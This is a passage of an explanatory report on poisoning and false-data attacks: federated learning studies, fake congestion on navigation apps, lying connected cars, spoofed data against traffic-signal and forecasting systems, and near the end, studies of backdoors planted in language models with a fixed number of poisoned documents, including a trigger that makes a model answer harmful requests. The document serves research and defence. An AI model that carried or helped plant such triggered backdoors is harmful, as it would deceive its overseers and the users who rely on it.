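Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each model by the highest accuracy it reached, which may also make the losses look smaller. A liar who ruined the model late in training would not lower the score. To match that score in practice, an operator would have to test the model after every round and keep the best version.

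The researchers also found that a simple limit on how much data each participant can contribute protects against false data. With up to 1% liars, false data did negligible harm on two of the three datasets even when each liar contributed 1,000 times as much data as an average honest participant. For systems run by up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, they found that false data had no effect. They considered false updates unlikely in such systems because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

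Some later researchers have accepted the criticism. *BadSampler* (2024) tests its new attack within the lower ranges. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) also warns that unrealistically high shares of liars may give a false picture of how well attacks work. It adds that computing a false update takes extra time. That could matter for cars, which may have little time to reply before they leave a roadside unit's range.

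Mouri and colleagues disagree that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. They argue that malware could spread through apps or software updates and poison each phone's model updates without a central controller. They cite past malware campaigns as precedents, but they don't estimate what share of participants such malware could reach. The lowest share they tested, 1%, is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for false updates. Their curves show that a few percent of liars can be very harmful, but not whether a large deployment would ever have that many.

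The argument that liars will make up only a small share of participants is weaker for vehicular networks. It assumes that the service can keep out fake participants, but Wang and colleagues filled Waze with vehicles that existed only in software. It also assumes a very large population. A city may have a million honest drivers, but if five cars report from a quiet street, one liar is 20% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks meant to lower accuracy in general, so their results are weak evidence about liars who agree to target one road.

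### Reading the curves

The table lists the reported losses of accuracy or recall. For neighbour learning, each share of liars is a fraction of the 94 cars that hold data.

| Study | What the score measures | Participants (picked per round) | Lie | Aggregation rule | Score without liars | Points lost at each share of liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | Recall for dogs | 50 (5) | Dogs labelled as cats | Mean | 69% | 2%: 0; 4%: 3; 10%: 8; 20%: 25; 30%: 50; 40%: 69; 50%: 69 |
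| Tolpegin and colleagues | Recall for trousers | 50 (5) | Trousers labelled as dresses | Mean | About 96% | 2%: 0.1; 4%: 0.4; 10%: 2; 20%: 2; 30%: 40; 40%: 45; 50%: 42 |
| Demir and colleagues | Accuracy, flooding attacks | 94 (neighbours in range) | All labels flipped | Mean of neighbours' models | 80% | 27%: 6; 50%: 14; 74%: 27 |
| Mouri and colleagues | Accuracy, shopping records | 10,000 (100) | False updates | SignGuard | 75% | 5%: 22; 20%: 73 |
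| Mouri and colleagues | Accuracy, shopping records | 10,000 (100) | False updates | Median | 72% | 20%: 45 |
| Mouri and colleagues | Accuracy, shopping records | 10,000 (100) | False updates | Mean | 75% | 20%: 71 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Accuracy, photos | 1,000 (25 to 50) | Flipped labels | Mean | 87% | 0.1%: 1.5 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Accuracy, photos | 1,000 (25 to 50) | False updates | Mean | 87% | 0.01%: 3.7 |

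The tasks differ too much to compare the rows exactly, but the kind of lie matters as much as the number of liars. In the shopping experiment, false updates from 5% of participants reduced accuracy more than flipped labels from half the cars did in the vehicle network.

Accuracy also has to be measured at enough shares of liars to show the shape of the curve. Someone who tested trousers only at 10% and 20% would have concluded that the liars were nearly harmless and missed the 40-point loss at 30%. For the same reason, it is risky to assume that a flat line stays flat beyond the highest share tested.

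Experiments that start from near-perfect accuracy can be similarly misleading. A model that reads handwritten digits, as in the experiment by Commey and colleagues, can lose much of its confidence before it starts making mistakes, but a model that distinguishes wet roads from icy ones may start making them after a much smaller loss.

Most of these studies also simplify how participants differ. Tolpegin and colleagues gave each participant a random portion of the same photos, so honest updates were unusually similar. Mouri and colleagues found that liars removed fewer points of accuracy as honest participants' data became more different. But accuracy without liars also fell, so the smaller loss doesn't mean the system became safer. The accuracy that remains matters more to users than the number of points lost.

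In small experiments, the share of liars also varies widely between rounds. With 50 participants, a single person is 2% of the total. If 10% of them lie and the server picks five participants per round, about 58% of rounds contain no liar, while in the rest liars send at least a fifth of the updates. With hundreds of participants per round, the share would stay much closer to 10%, and the curve could look different. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this with 1% liars and found that the number of participants picked made no noticeable difference, except when the server used plain averaging and the liars sent false updates. In that case, picking more participants increased the damage because more rounds included a liar.

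## How false traffic reports lengthen journeys

### How a false jam becomes a real one

A false report can lengthen journeys only if drivers act on it. When they do, they change the traffic, and later reports describe the changed traffic. The result is a loop:

1. A liar reports that cars are crawling along a road that is in fact clear.
2. The aggregation rule lets some or all of the lie through, and the map shows a longer travel time for that road.
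3. Drivers who trust the map take another route.
4. The other route fills up and slows down.
5. Cars on it truthfully report the delay. The map now shows two jams, one false and one real, and more drivers turn off onto a third route.
6. Fewer honest drivers remain on the first road to report that it is clear, so the lie lasts longer.

Suppose 1,200 cars an hour drive between two towns. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The side road takes 16 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. With 1,000 cars on the main road and 200 on the side road, both take 20 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. A false report then adds 12 minutes to the map's estimated time for the main road, and 300 drivers switch to the side road. The main road now takes 17 minutes and the side road 26.

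The 300 drivers who switched lose six minutes each, as do the 200 who were already on the side road, even if they have never used the app. The 700 who stayed on the main road save three minutes each. The average journey time for all 1,200 drivers rises from 20 minutes to 20.75. A study of this lie could therefore report a 30% delay, a 4% delay or a 15% saving, depending on whose journeys it counted.

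The average delay also depends heavily on how many drivers believe the false report. If 600 switch instead of 300, the side road takes 32 minutes and the average trip takes 26, so the average delay is eight times as long.

### Fake jams on Waze and Google Maps

Tests on real services have confirmed the early steps of the loop. *Ghost Riders*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, showed that a single simulated device could report false congestion on Waze and make the app reroute its users automatically. The team created the jams on a remote road near Baird, Texas, between 2 and 5 a.m. to avoid disturbing real traffic, according to Softpedia's *Google addressed some of the issues, but not all*. Waze's staff did not notice the fake jams. Waze said, according to the security company Sophos, that no similar attack had happened outside tests with willing participants, but its reply mostly concerned a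 separate flaw that let attackers follow individual drivers.

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed nearly empty streets as jammed. The phones really were on those streets and moving slowly, but Google Maps wrongly counted each one as a car. Checking the phones' locations would therefore not have exposed the trick.

Neither case shows how much time drivers lost. Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025) note in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* that researchers can't ethically disrupt a real city's traffic to find out. So the travel time figures come from simulations.

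### Cars that pass on the latest report

In a simulation published in 2008, Kraus and colleagues modelled a city centre with 50 junctions and 150 main roads. A fifth of the cars, the connected cars, had radios and exchanged road data when they met. The rest learned only from the roads they drove on. Each simulation covered six periods of six hours, which can be thought of as six days. The same cars made the same trips every day and remembered the data they had collected. The researchers ran 25 simulations for each experiment, using five traffic patterns.

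The liars were randomly chosen connected cars. Each worked out its shortest route and then reported a random travel time, higher than the network's average, for every road still ahead of it. It also ignored every report of heavy traffic, to avoid being misled by its own lies or other liars'. Honest cars took the route that looked quickest and sometimes recalculated it when new data arrived.

The table gives average trip times over all six days, relative to the same cars' trips without liars.

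| Lying cars | Share of 70,000 cars | Share of 8,000 connected cars | Honest connected cars | Unconnected cars | Lying cars' own trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.05% | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.53 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2.13 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 2.21 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
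| 64 | 0.09% | 0.8% | 2.21 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| 80 | 0.11% | 1% | 2.12 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 0.14% | 1.25% | 2.10 | 1.27 | 1.26 |

The table has two columns for the share of liars because the paper gives more than one population. About 70,000 cars passed through the network in each six-hour period, with about 3,500 on the roads at any moment, but for one of its experiments the paper gives about 8,000 connected and 32,000 unconnected cars, or 40,000 in total. Kraus and colleagues don't explain the difference. Whichever figure is right, 32 liars were less than half a percent of the connected cars, and they more than doubled the journey times of the honest ones.

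Such a small number of liars was enough because each car kept and passed on only the latest figure for each road. If 100 cars have reported a road clear, one newer false report replaces all of theirs. If the cars averaged the reports instead, the false one would have a weight of only about one in 100.

A false report that a clear road is jammed also keeps away the drivers who could disprove it, whereas a false report that a jammed road is clear attracts cars that soon discover the jam and tell others. Kraus and colleagues had their selfish drivers report false jams partly for this reason.

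False figures also accumulated over the six days. On the first day, 32 liars lengthened honest connected cars' trips by 17%. The increase averaged 113% over all six days, so it must have averaged about 130% over the last five.

Harm stopped growing at around 50 liars. One likely reason is that they were running out of roads to lie about. If a typical route had six roads ahead, 25 liars with no roads in common could cover all 150 roads. Real routes overlap, so covering every road would take more liars, but probably not hundreds.

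Kraus and colleagues explain the slight improvement from 64 liars to 100 in a similar way. Drivers choose a route by comparing roads, so a lie about one road matters because it makes the others look better. When nearly every road looks jammed, the false figures largely cancel out, and some drivers end up on clear roads. This fits the first day's results, when lies had not yet spread far and the harm kept rising up to 100 liars, at which point trips took 63% longer. The later improvement is small, though, and some of it may be chance.

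Unconnected cars did not receive the false reports. With 32 liars, their trips took 25% longer only because connected cars crowded onto their roads. This figure may be too high. A single liar appeared to lengthen unconnected cars' trips by 6% but those of honest connected cars by only 1%, which is odd if the liar was the cause. Unconnected cars' trips also still took about 5% longer when Kraus and colleagues tested defences that removed nearly all of the harm to connected cars. Perhaps 5 percentage points of the 25% increase therefore come from some other difference between the simulations.

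The liars did less damage when they all lied about the same 13 main roads. Averaged over the different numbers of liars, honest connected cars' trips took 7% longer, compared with about 70% longer when each liar lied about its own route. A car that lies about its own route meets other cars that are about to use the same roads. Lies about a distant main road took longer to reach the drivers there, who had newer data by then.

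The lies did more harm when roads were already congested, because diverted cars had fewer places to go. When the researchers jammed 13 main roads and had 100 liars misreport their own routes, honest connected cars took 2.61 times as long as without liars, and unconnected cars 1.75 times as long. In the ordinary network, the figures were 2.10 and 1.27.

### When lying pays

The liars in these simulations rarely saved themselves much time. A single liar shortened its trips by about 2%, a statistically significant gain. From the second day on, groups of two to eight liars also averaged slightly shorter trips, but those differences could have been due to chance. With 16 liars, the liars' average trip was slightly longer than without any lies, and with 100 it was about a quarter longer.

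A liar's route may include roads that other liars have filled with diverted traffic. Liars also ignore all reports of heavy traffic, so they drive into real jams.

In another experiment by Kraus and colleagues, the effect of lying changed from day to day. Six liars shared a starting point and destination, and the researchers partly blocked one road on their route so that only one car could pass every 30 seconds. On the first day, the liars' trips took 38% longer than they would have without the lies. Their reports travelled no faster than they did, so they could not divert the cars ahead, and the liars ignored warnings about the blocked road. By the second day the lies had spread, other drivers avoided the route, and the liars' trips were 5% shorter than without lies. The gain was gone by the third day, and from the fourth day onwards their trips were again slightly longer than without lies.

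Honest connected cars making the same trip did much worse, taking 27% longer than normal on the first day and 102% longer on the sixth. *On the Benefits of Cheating by Self-Interested Agents in Vehicular Networks* (Lin, Kraus and Shavitt, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, gives their journey time on the fourth day as 2.93 times normal, while the later version gives 1.93. The figures for the neighbouring days are 1.86 and 2.00, so 2.93 is almost certainly a misprint.

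The researchers also tested whether a driver could use false reports to clear the road for someone leaving later, such as a spouse. The second driver's trips were 10% longer on the first day and 8% shorter on the sixth, with no significant gain overall. But by the sixth day, honest connected cars on the same route took 39% longer.

Parking is a simpler case because a space taken by one car is unavailable to others. *Robust cooperative car-parking* (Aliedani, Loke and Glaser, 2020) simulated 80 cars looking for places in a car park with 120 free spaces. Cars told each other by radio which areas were full. A lying car told any car heading for the liar's preferred area that it was full and suggested another. The researchers measured how far drivers then had to walk to the building, not how long they drove.

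With 20% liars, honest and lying drivers walked about equally far. At 30%, the liars walked noticeably less. Their advantage then shrank as more drivers lied, and it was gone at 80%, when liars were sending most cars, including each other's, away from the building. As on the roads, lying helped the liars only while enough other drivers were honest. But liars had to make up a much larger share of drivers to gain anything when parking, perhaps because honest drivers could see on arrival whether an area had spaces.

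Aliedani and colleagues first let cars give advice based only on what they had seen. When cars could also repeat advice they had received, lying by 30% of the cars diverted more cars from the best parking spaces. One car never found a space, although there were 40 more spaces than cars.

Liars did better when they cooperated. Ten of the 80 cars formed a group, trusted only one another and told everyone else that the two areas nearest the building were full. All ten parked in those areas, which had 14 spaces in total. Later arrivals took the other four spaces when cars did not repeat advice, but those spaces stayed empty when cars did repeat it, because honest cars were still spreading the lie after every liar had parked.

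### Fake cars on a server's map

A navigation service usually combines many reports about each road, so a single false report shouldn't replace all the honest data. Söderhäll and colleagues tested what fake participants could do to such a service in a traffic simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt. The simulation had 187,500 vehicles a day, half of which used a navigation app that reported their position and speed every second. The server took the mean speed on each road for each second, averaged these means over the last five minutes and sent drivers along the fastest route. The liar controlled fake participants, called Sybil identities, that reported slow journeys along chosen roads although the cars didn't exist.

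According to the paper's abstract, the attack increased average travel time by 20% with Sybil identities making up 3% of the app's users. That average covers only the drivers who avoided the targeted roads because of the false reports, and only the part of their route that changed. If a driver's detour replaces five minutes of a 30-minute trip, a 20% increase adds one minute, or about 3% of the whole journey.

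The 3% also needs a qualification, because Sybil identities made up 76% of the app users on the targeted roads during the attack. The server calculated a separate mean for each road, so the effect on a road depended on the share of false reports about that road, as in the earlier example of the icy photos.

Suppose real cars drive at 50 km/h, and in any given second three quarters of the apparent cars on the road are fakes reporting 1.8 km/h, the speed used in these attacks. The mean reported speed is then about 14 km/h, so the trip along that road appears to take more than three times as long as it does. Each fake also sends more reports than a real car because it appears to stay on the road longer. At one report per second, a real car at 50 km/h sends about seven reports while crossing a 100-metre stretch, and a fake at 1.8 km/h sends 200.

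The number of fake users needed to divert one particular driver depended on how many real users were nearby. On three roads with no other users, a single fake was enough if it reported a low enough speed. Busier roads required between four and twelve. The false delay also had to make the driver's usual route look slower than the next best one. During the morning rush hour the alternatives were slow too, so the false delay had to be longer.

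This creates the same kind of loop as before. Once the false jam diverts real users, fewer honest reports remain to raise the mean speed, so the liar could keep the jam on the map with fewer fake reports.

The researchers ran 54 attacks, one for each combination of six sets of roads, three durations and three times of day. In one hour-long evening attack, 302 fewer of the affected drivers used the road that lost the most traffic, and 110 more used the road that gained the most. Journey times rose more predictably when the attack covered roads on several main routes across the city than when it covered neighbouring roads on a single route. Cars leaving a single blocked route could often find a good way round.

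Attacks during the morning rush generally diverted more of the affected drivers but delayed them less. In a few cases, the diverted cars lost less time to slow traffic than they had on their original roads. The drivers who still entered the targeted roads showed no clear trend, so the simulation gives little evidence that the false reports helped them.

### False reports that a jammed road is clear

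Liars can also cause a jam by making a crowded road seem like the better route. In *A Robust Eco-Routing Protocol Against Malicious Data in Vehicular Networks* (2015), Basaras, Maglaras and colleagues simulated 150 cars choosing between a 190-metre route and a 275-metre one. Cars on the short route had to move into a single lane where the two routes merged, so it jammed if too many cars took it. Roadside units averaged the travel times and CO₂ emissions that cars reported and told approaching cars which way to go. When the reports were honest, the units sent a quarter of the cars along the longer route and avoided the worst of the jam.

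Some liars drove the short route and claimed to have driven the long one, so that delays on the short route counted against the long one. Only about 8% of cars then took the long route. Mean travel time rose by 31% and emissions by 20%.

Other liars gave the correct route but false measurements. They had only a minor effect when they made up 8.6% of the cars, but at 30%, travel time rose by more than 25%. It took a far larger share of liars to slow traffic than in the car-to-car simulation by Kraus and colleagues, partly because each roadside unit averaged the reports it received. Basaras and colleagues found that a single liar could have no effect.

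Basaras and colleagues assumed that these liars falsified only their emissions, because a roadside unit can time a trip itself. The false emissions reports still lengthened journeys. The units chose a route by an equally weighted vote among travel time, emissions and distance. The distance vote always went to the short route, so false emissions figures could give that route a majority even when the true travel times favoured the long one.

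The units also discarded reports after 30 seconds, so the system could recover quickly. Groups of three liars raised travel time by about 24% when they reported every six seconds and by 15% when they reported every 14 seconds. In the 2008 simulation, by contrast, a car could carry a false figure from one day to the next if nothing newer replaced it.

### When honest reports lengthen journeys

All these studies compare traffic with lies to traffic with honest information. That doesn't show whether honest information was helping in the first place.

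In the example of the two towns, if the false report had persuaded only 100 drivers to leave the main road, the main road would have taken 19 minutes and the side road 22. The average trip would have dropped from 20 minutes to 19.75. With accurate information, too many drivers choose the main road because each picks the faster route without counting the delay they cause to others. A false report that diverts only some of them can accidentally correct this, although the diverted drivers still lose time.

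Litescu, Viswanathan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Information Uncertainty in Road Transportation Systems*, studied inaccurate traffic information in a simulation where no one lied. About 1,000 cars chose between a 500-metre road with recurring jams and an alternative, which was 875 metres long in the main experiments. The researchers varied how many drivers received live speeds, how many cars supplied them and how precise the speeds were. They reduced precision by dividing the range from zero to 19 metres per second into a few bands and reporting only the midpoint of the band each speed fell into.

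When 40% of drivers used the information, having more cars supply data helped, but going beyond 20% of cars added little. When every driver used it, more sources and more precise speeds made the average trip longer, because the recommendation changed more often and large groups of cars switched roads together. A car that had already turned onto the long road couldn't turn back when the advice changed. Less precise speeds made the recommendation steadier and shortened the average trip.

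The differences were only a few seconds on trips of about a minute and a half, and the network had just two routes. Litescu and colleagues also studied rounding and missing data, which do not favour one road the way a liar does. Their result is therefore not evidence that lies are harmless.

Accurate warnings can also make accidents more likely. In *On Partial Adoption of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication*, Gould and Brown model drivers who choose between careful and reckless driving, with some cars able to receive warnings of accidents ahead. Every warning is true, but drivers who could have received one and didn't may conclude that the road is safe and drive less carefully. In one example, with 70% of cars equipped, showing the warnings raised the probability of an accident from 0.10 to about 0.119.

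That result concerns accidents, and the model does not include routes or traffic jams. For congestion, Gould and Brown cite earlier work on the informational Braess paradox, in which telling some drivers about an additional road can make those drivers' own journeys longer.

The two larger simulations of lying started from conditions in which honest information was useful. Söderhäll and colleagues checked that their app, without fakes, gave shorter journeys than the simulator's standard routing. Kraus and colleagues connected 20% of the cars because routing had worked best in earlier experiments with 20% to 30% connected. In a city where nearly everyone follows the same app, honest information might already cause some congestion, and the extra delay from lies could be larger or smaller than in these simulations.

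The results from Kraus and colleagues don't show whether drivers would do better to ignore the shared data, because they compare each car only with itself. With 32 liars, honest connected cars took 2.13 times as long as before, and unconnected cars took 1.25 times as long. If both groups made similar trips, the connected cars ended up slower unless sharing data had previously made their journey times at least 41% shorter than those of unconnected cars.

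## When a few well-placed reports are enough

In the car-to-car simulations by Kraus and colleagues, the same share of liars did far more harm by lying about their own routes than by all lying about the same main roads. So harm depends on ε and also on where a report enters the system, when it arrives and how much the system infers from it.

### One car at the back of an imaginary queue

The Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, sets traffic lights using the position and speed that connected cars broadcast. A computer beside the junction works out when each car will reach the lights and chooses the green times that minimise total delay. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, the system cut total delay by 26.6%. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal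 Control*, simulated how much delay a single car sending false data could cause. The car's messages are signed with its own valid certificate, and only its position and speed are falsified.

Many cars have no radio, so I-SIG has to estimate where they are. If fewer than 95% of cars are connected, it finds the connected car that has stopped farthest from the lights in each lane and assumes that a line of stopped cars fills the space in front of it. It counts one car for every 6.56 metres of that line. If a car reports that it has stopped 300 metres back in an empty lane, I-SIG adds about 45 cars that don't exist. The simulated junction usually had about 100 real cars. I-SIG gives the imaginary queue a long green light while real drivers wait in other lanes.

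Honest drivers' reports can't outweigh the liar's, because the estimated queue length depends on the most distant report rather than an average. Reports from connected cars that have stopped nearer the lights don't contradict the false one. The only limit on the lie is the edge of the junction's map, about 300 metres away.

A different lie did more harm to a single signal plan. By default, I-SIG plans only two stages ahead, which gives each direction one green light, and it prefers plans that leave the fewest cars unserved. If one car appears to be arriving very late, I-SIG keeps that car's light green for longer, which delays everyone waiting for a later light. Chen and colleagues tried every possible lie of this type in 873 simulated traffic situations where all cars were connected. The worst lie in each situation raised total delay by 68.1% on average. If I-SIG normally cuts delay by 26.6%,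 such a lie would leave drivers with about 23.4% more delay than without the system (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234).

Planning further ahead largely fixes this problem, because the late car can wait for a second green light. With five stages, the worst lie added only 11.5%. But the developers told Chen and colleagues that planning even three stages took their roadside computer more than three seconds, which was too risky when a plan has to be ready within five to seven seconds.

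The table compares the average effect of the worst lie on a single plan with the effect of lying continuously for an hour. The hour-long tests used the map of a real junction and traffic the researchers had counted there.

| Lie | Stages planned | Connected cars | Added delay, one plan | Added delay, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very late arrival | 2 | 100% | 68% | 67% |
| Very late arrival | 2 | 25–75% | 60–61% | 46–64% |
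| Other false arrival times | 5 | 100% | 11.5% | 5% |
| Car stopped far back | 5 | 25–75% | 34–35% | 133–193% |

The queue lie did much more harm over an hour because its effects accumulated. With five stages, I-SIG can postpone some cars to a later green light, and the next lie can postpone them again. Left-turn lanes filled up until the queues blocked the straight-ahead lanes. On one road during such a jam, 22% of cars took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute. The longer plan therefore protects against false late arrivals but not false queues.

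Three years later, *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (Xiang, Niu and colleagues, 2021) still described the current algorithm as highly vulnerable. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Shen, Wan and colleagues) proposed checking cars' messages against roadside cameras and similar sensors. In simulations, the detector caught at least 95% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 7% or less. The detector is a proposed addition and doesn't show that anyone has changed the controllers on real roads.

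### A small slowdown that becomes a predicted jam

A few false reports can also have a large effect on forecasting models, which learn their rules from data, unlike the hand-written rules of I-SIG. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, tested this using PEMS-BAY, a set of speed records from 325 road sensors, and a model that predicts the speed at each sensor from recent readings there and at connected sensors.

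In one example, the attacker falsified the readings from five neighbouring sensors on a freeway and from the sensors directly connected to them. The readings fell from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looked like the start of ordinary congestion. The model predicted a jam at 31 mph, but the true speed was 68.1 mph.

A neural network could produce this result because its prediction can fall outside the range of its inputs. The mean of a set of speeds always lies between the lowest and the highest, so reports of 58.6 mph could never pull it down to 31. The network may have learned that a smooth slowdown across several neighbouring sensors usually comes before a jam, and the attacker shaped the false readings to look like such a slowdown.

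The model had already finished training, so this attack is evasion rather than poisoning, and the forecasts should recover once the readings are correct again. The network-wide error barely rose, because five forecasts that are each wrong by 37 mph add only about 0.6 mph to an average over 325 sensors.

Zhang compared three defences. The first two use adversarial training, in which the model is trained on falsified readings so that it learns to predict correctly despite them. One, RDAT, uses readings that the attacker can change only by a limited amount. The other uses the same kind of imitation congestion as in the freeway example. The third defence, VetTraffic, adds a detector to this second model. The detector compares each sensor's readings with those from sensors upstream and downstream, and checks how they change over time. The model then receives a suspicion score for each sensor along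 with the original readings, and can give suspicious readings less weight.

| Defence | Forecast in the freeway example | Predicted time for five miles | Average error on the attacked roads in wider tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 mph | 9.7 min | 41.1 mph |
| RDAT | Not reported | Not reported | 39.7 mph |
| Training on imitation congestion | 53.9 mph | 5.6 min | 14.3 mph |
| VetTraffic | 60.3 mph | 5.0 min | 11.9 mph |

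A five-mile trip takes 4.4 minutes at the true speed. Zhang reports that the attack made the predicted trip 26% longer, which matches the forecast of 53.9 mph from the model trained on imitation congestion. The predicted trip would be about 120% longer without a defence and still about 13% longer with VetTraffic.

Zhang considers 26% enough to make drivers change route, but did not simulate drivers. On this trip, 26% is about 70 seconds, enough to divert only drivers who have another route that is almost as fast.

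VetTraffic had a smaller error than training on imitation congestion in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. Its advantage usually grew when the attacker falsified a wider area than in training. RDAT did worse than no defence in five combinations, although it beat both other methods in one. A model that resists one kind of false reading may therefore be no safer against another.

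VetTraffic also has to avoid flagging real congestion. It flagged none of the slowest quarter of genuine readings, compared with 62% to 100% of the false ones. Those slow readings may include few sudden or unusual events, and Zhang acknowledges that a real event resembling an attack could trigger a false alarm.

The attacker in these tests knew the whole model, so the results are a worst case. But detailed knowledge helped little in choosing which sensors to falsify. In a separate test of a simpler attack, picking the five sensors with the most connections on a public road map did the most damage in three of four cases, and picking five random sensors did more in the fourth. Error was measured on the same roads whose readings were falsified, so concentrating the false readings there probably mattered more than finding especially influential sensors.

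### False travel times across a city

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) simulated how drivers respond to false travel times. They used a simplified road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments, and two smaller artificial networks. At every junction, drivers tend to choose the road that looks fastest based on the travel times they receive. The attacker can add false delays to any of those times.

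The attacker learned by trial and error which delays to add, and when, to keep the most vehicles on the road. The simpler attacks used for comparison included one that divided a fixed amount of false delay among roads according to how many vehicles were heading for each, and another that added random delays in one part of the network. Measured by total travel time, the trained attacker was 11% to 22% more effective than the best simpler attack. Choosing the place and time carefully helped, but a simple rule based on traffic volume or area caused much of the same damage.

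The experiment doesn't show how few false reports are enough, because the attacker could see every vehicle and falsify delays on every road, with no fixed limit on their size. The main restraint was a detector that blocked all further false reports once it identified the attack.

False information can also reach drivers without passing through the shared model. Eghtesad and colleagues cite work by Waniek and colleagues on malicious text messages that influence drivers' choice of route. A navigation service can't filter out such messages by checking its own traffic reports, although it will receive truthful reports of any jam they cause.

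### Changing the training data towards a chosen model

An attacker who can alter the training data may want the finished model to make one particular mistake, such as classifying trucks as bikes. In *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested Waze, studied how to steer models used in intelligent transportation systems (ITS) towards such a mistake.

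Many transport models include fixed limits. For instance, a model that estimates the queue at a traffic light may need to include the shortest and longest possible green times. Attacks on other models often use the gradient to decide how to change the data, but a limit can create a sharp corner where no gradient exists. Moving the data one way from such a corner may have a different effect from moving it the other way, so the researchers calculate the effect in each direction separately and choose the change that brings the model closest to the target.

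The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this step brings the model as close to the target as the attacker likes. There must be some permitted version of the data that can produce the target model, and a small change in the data must never cause an abrupt change in the trained model. The attacker must also know all the training data and the model itself. They illustrate the method in a simulation with a model that detects lane changes from vehicle movements, and compare it with gradient-based attacks.

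The attack limits the total change to the data, and the result doesn't specify a share of liars. Many slightly altered records can therefore count the same as a few heavily altered ones. The proof shows that the method can reach an attainable target, but not that every harmful target is attainable with changes small enough to go unnoticed.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Language models provide the clearest evidence that the share of false data can be the wrong measure. They learn to predict text by training on huge collections of documents, many from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly changed as the collections grew. If the attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, larger collections would require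 more poisoned documents.

The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

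In models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well across sizes, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the larger amount of clean text they train on. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents also mattered most when the team trained the same model on half or twice the usual amount of text. Another likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever appeared in clean documents, so extra clean text would teach the model almost nothing about what should follow it. As with the photos of icy roads, false examples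 would still make up a large share of the relevant ones even as their share of the whole collection fell.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. The trigger made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for models with one billion and eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

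The timing of the poisoned examples also mattered. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them appeared in the same training step. The researchers think the model may need to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

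Souly and colleagues studied only simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests a more complicated hidden behaviour in a four-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts after the last stage of training. When 0.01% or 0.0005% was poisoned, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

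If those percentages refer to tokens, 0.0005% is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to produce gibberish. Twenty times as much poisoned text, at 0.01%, was not enough for the more complicated behaviour. At the highest share, the backdoor trigger worked far more often after the later stages of training than before them. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

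Adding clean data can also help. In an experiment in *Pick Your Poison* (2026), doubling the clean data stopped the attack when each training step used the whole dataset, but only weakened it when each step used a small random batch, as is usual for large models.

The near-constant number applies to hidden behaviours, not to damage in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting ordinary text when part of their training data was corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was roughly

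Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1, adding enough clean text to reduce the poisoned share to a tenth would also reduce the damage to about a tenth.

In theory, a is normally 2 for a sufficiently smooth training problem. On the traffic map, this is because false reports shift the speed by ε(L − μ), which adds a squared error of ε²(L − μ)². Halving ε therefore cuts that error to a quarter. In the language models, however, a was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues show that data with rare but very influential examples can produce such exponents in a simpler model, and they propose a similar explanation for language models.

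## Robust aggregation, which limits liars without identifying them

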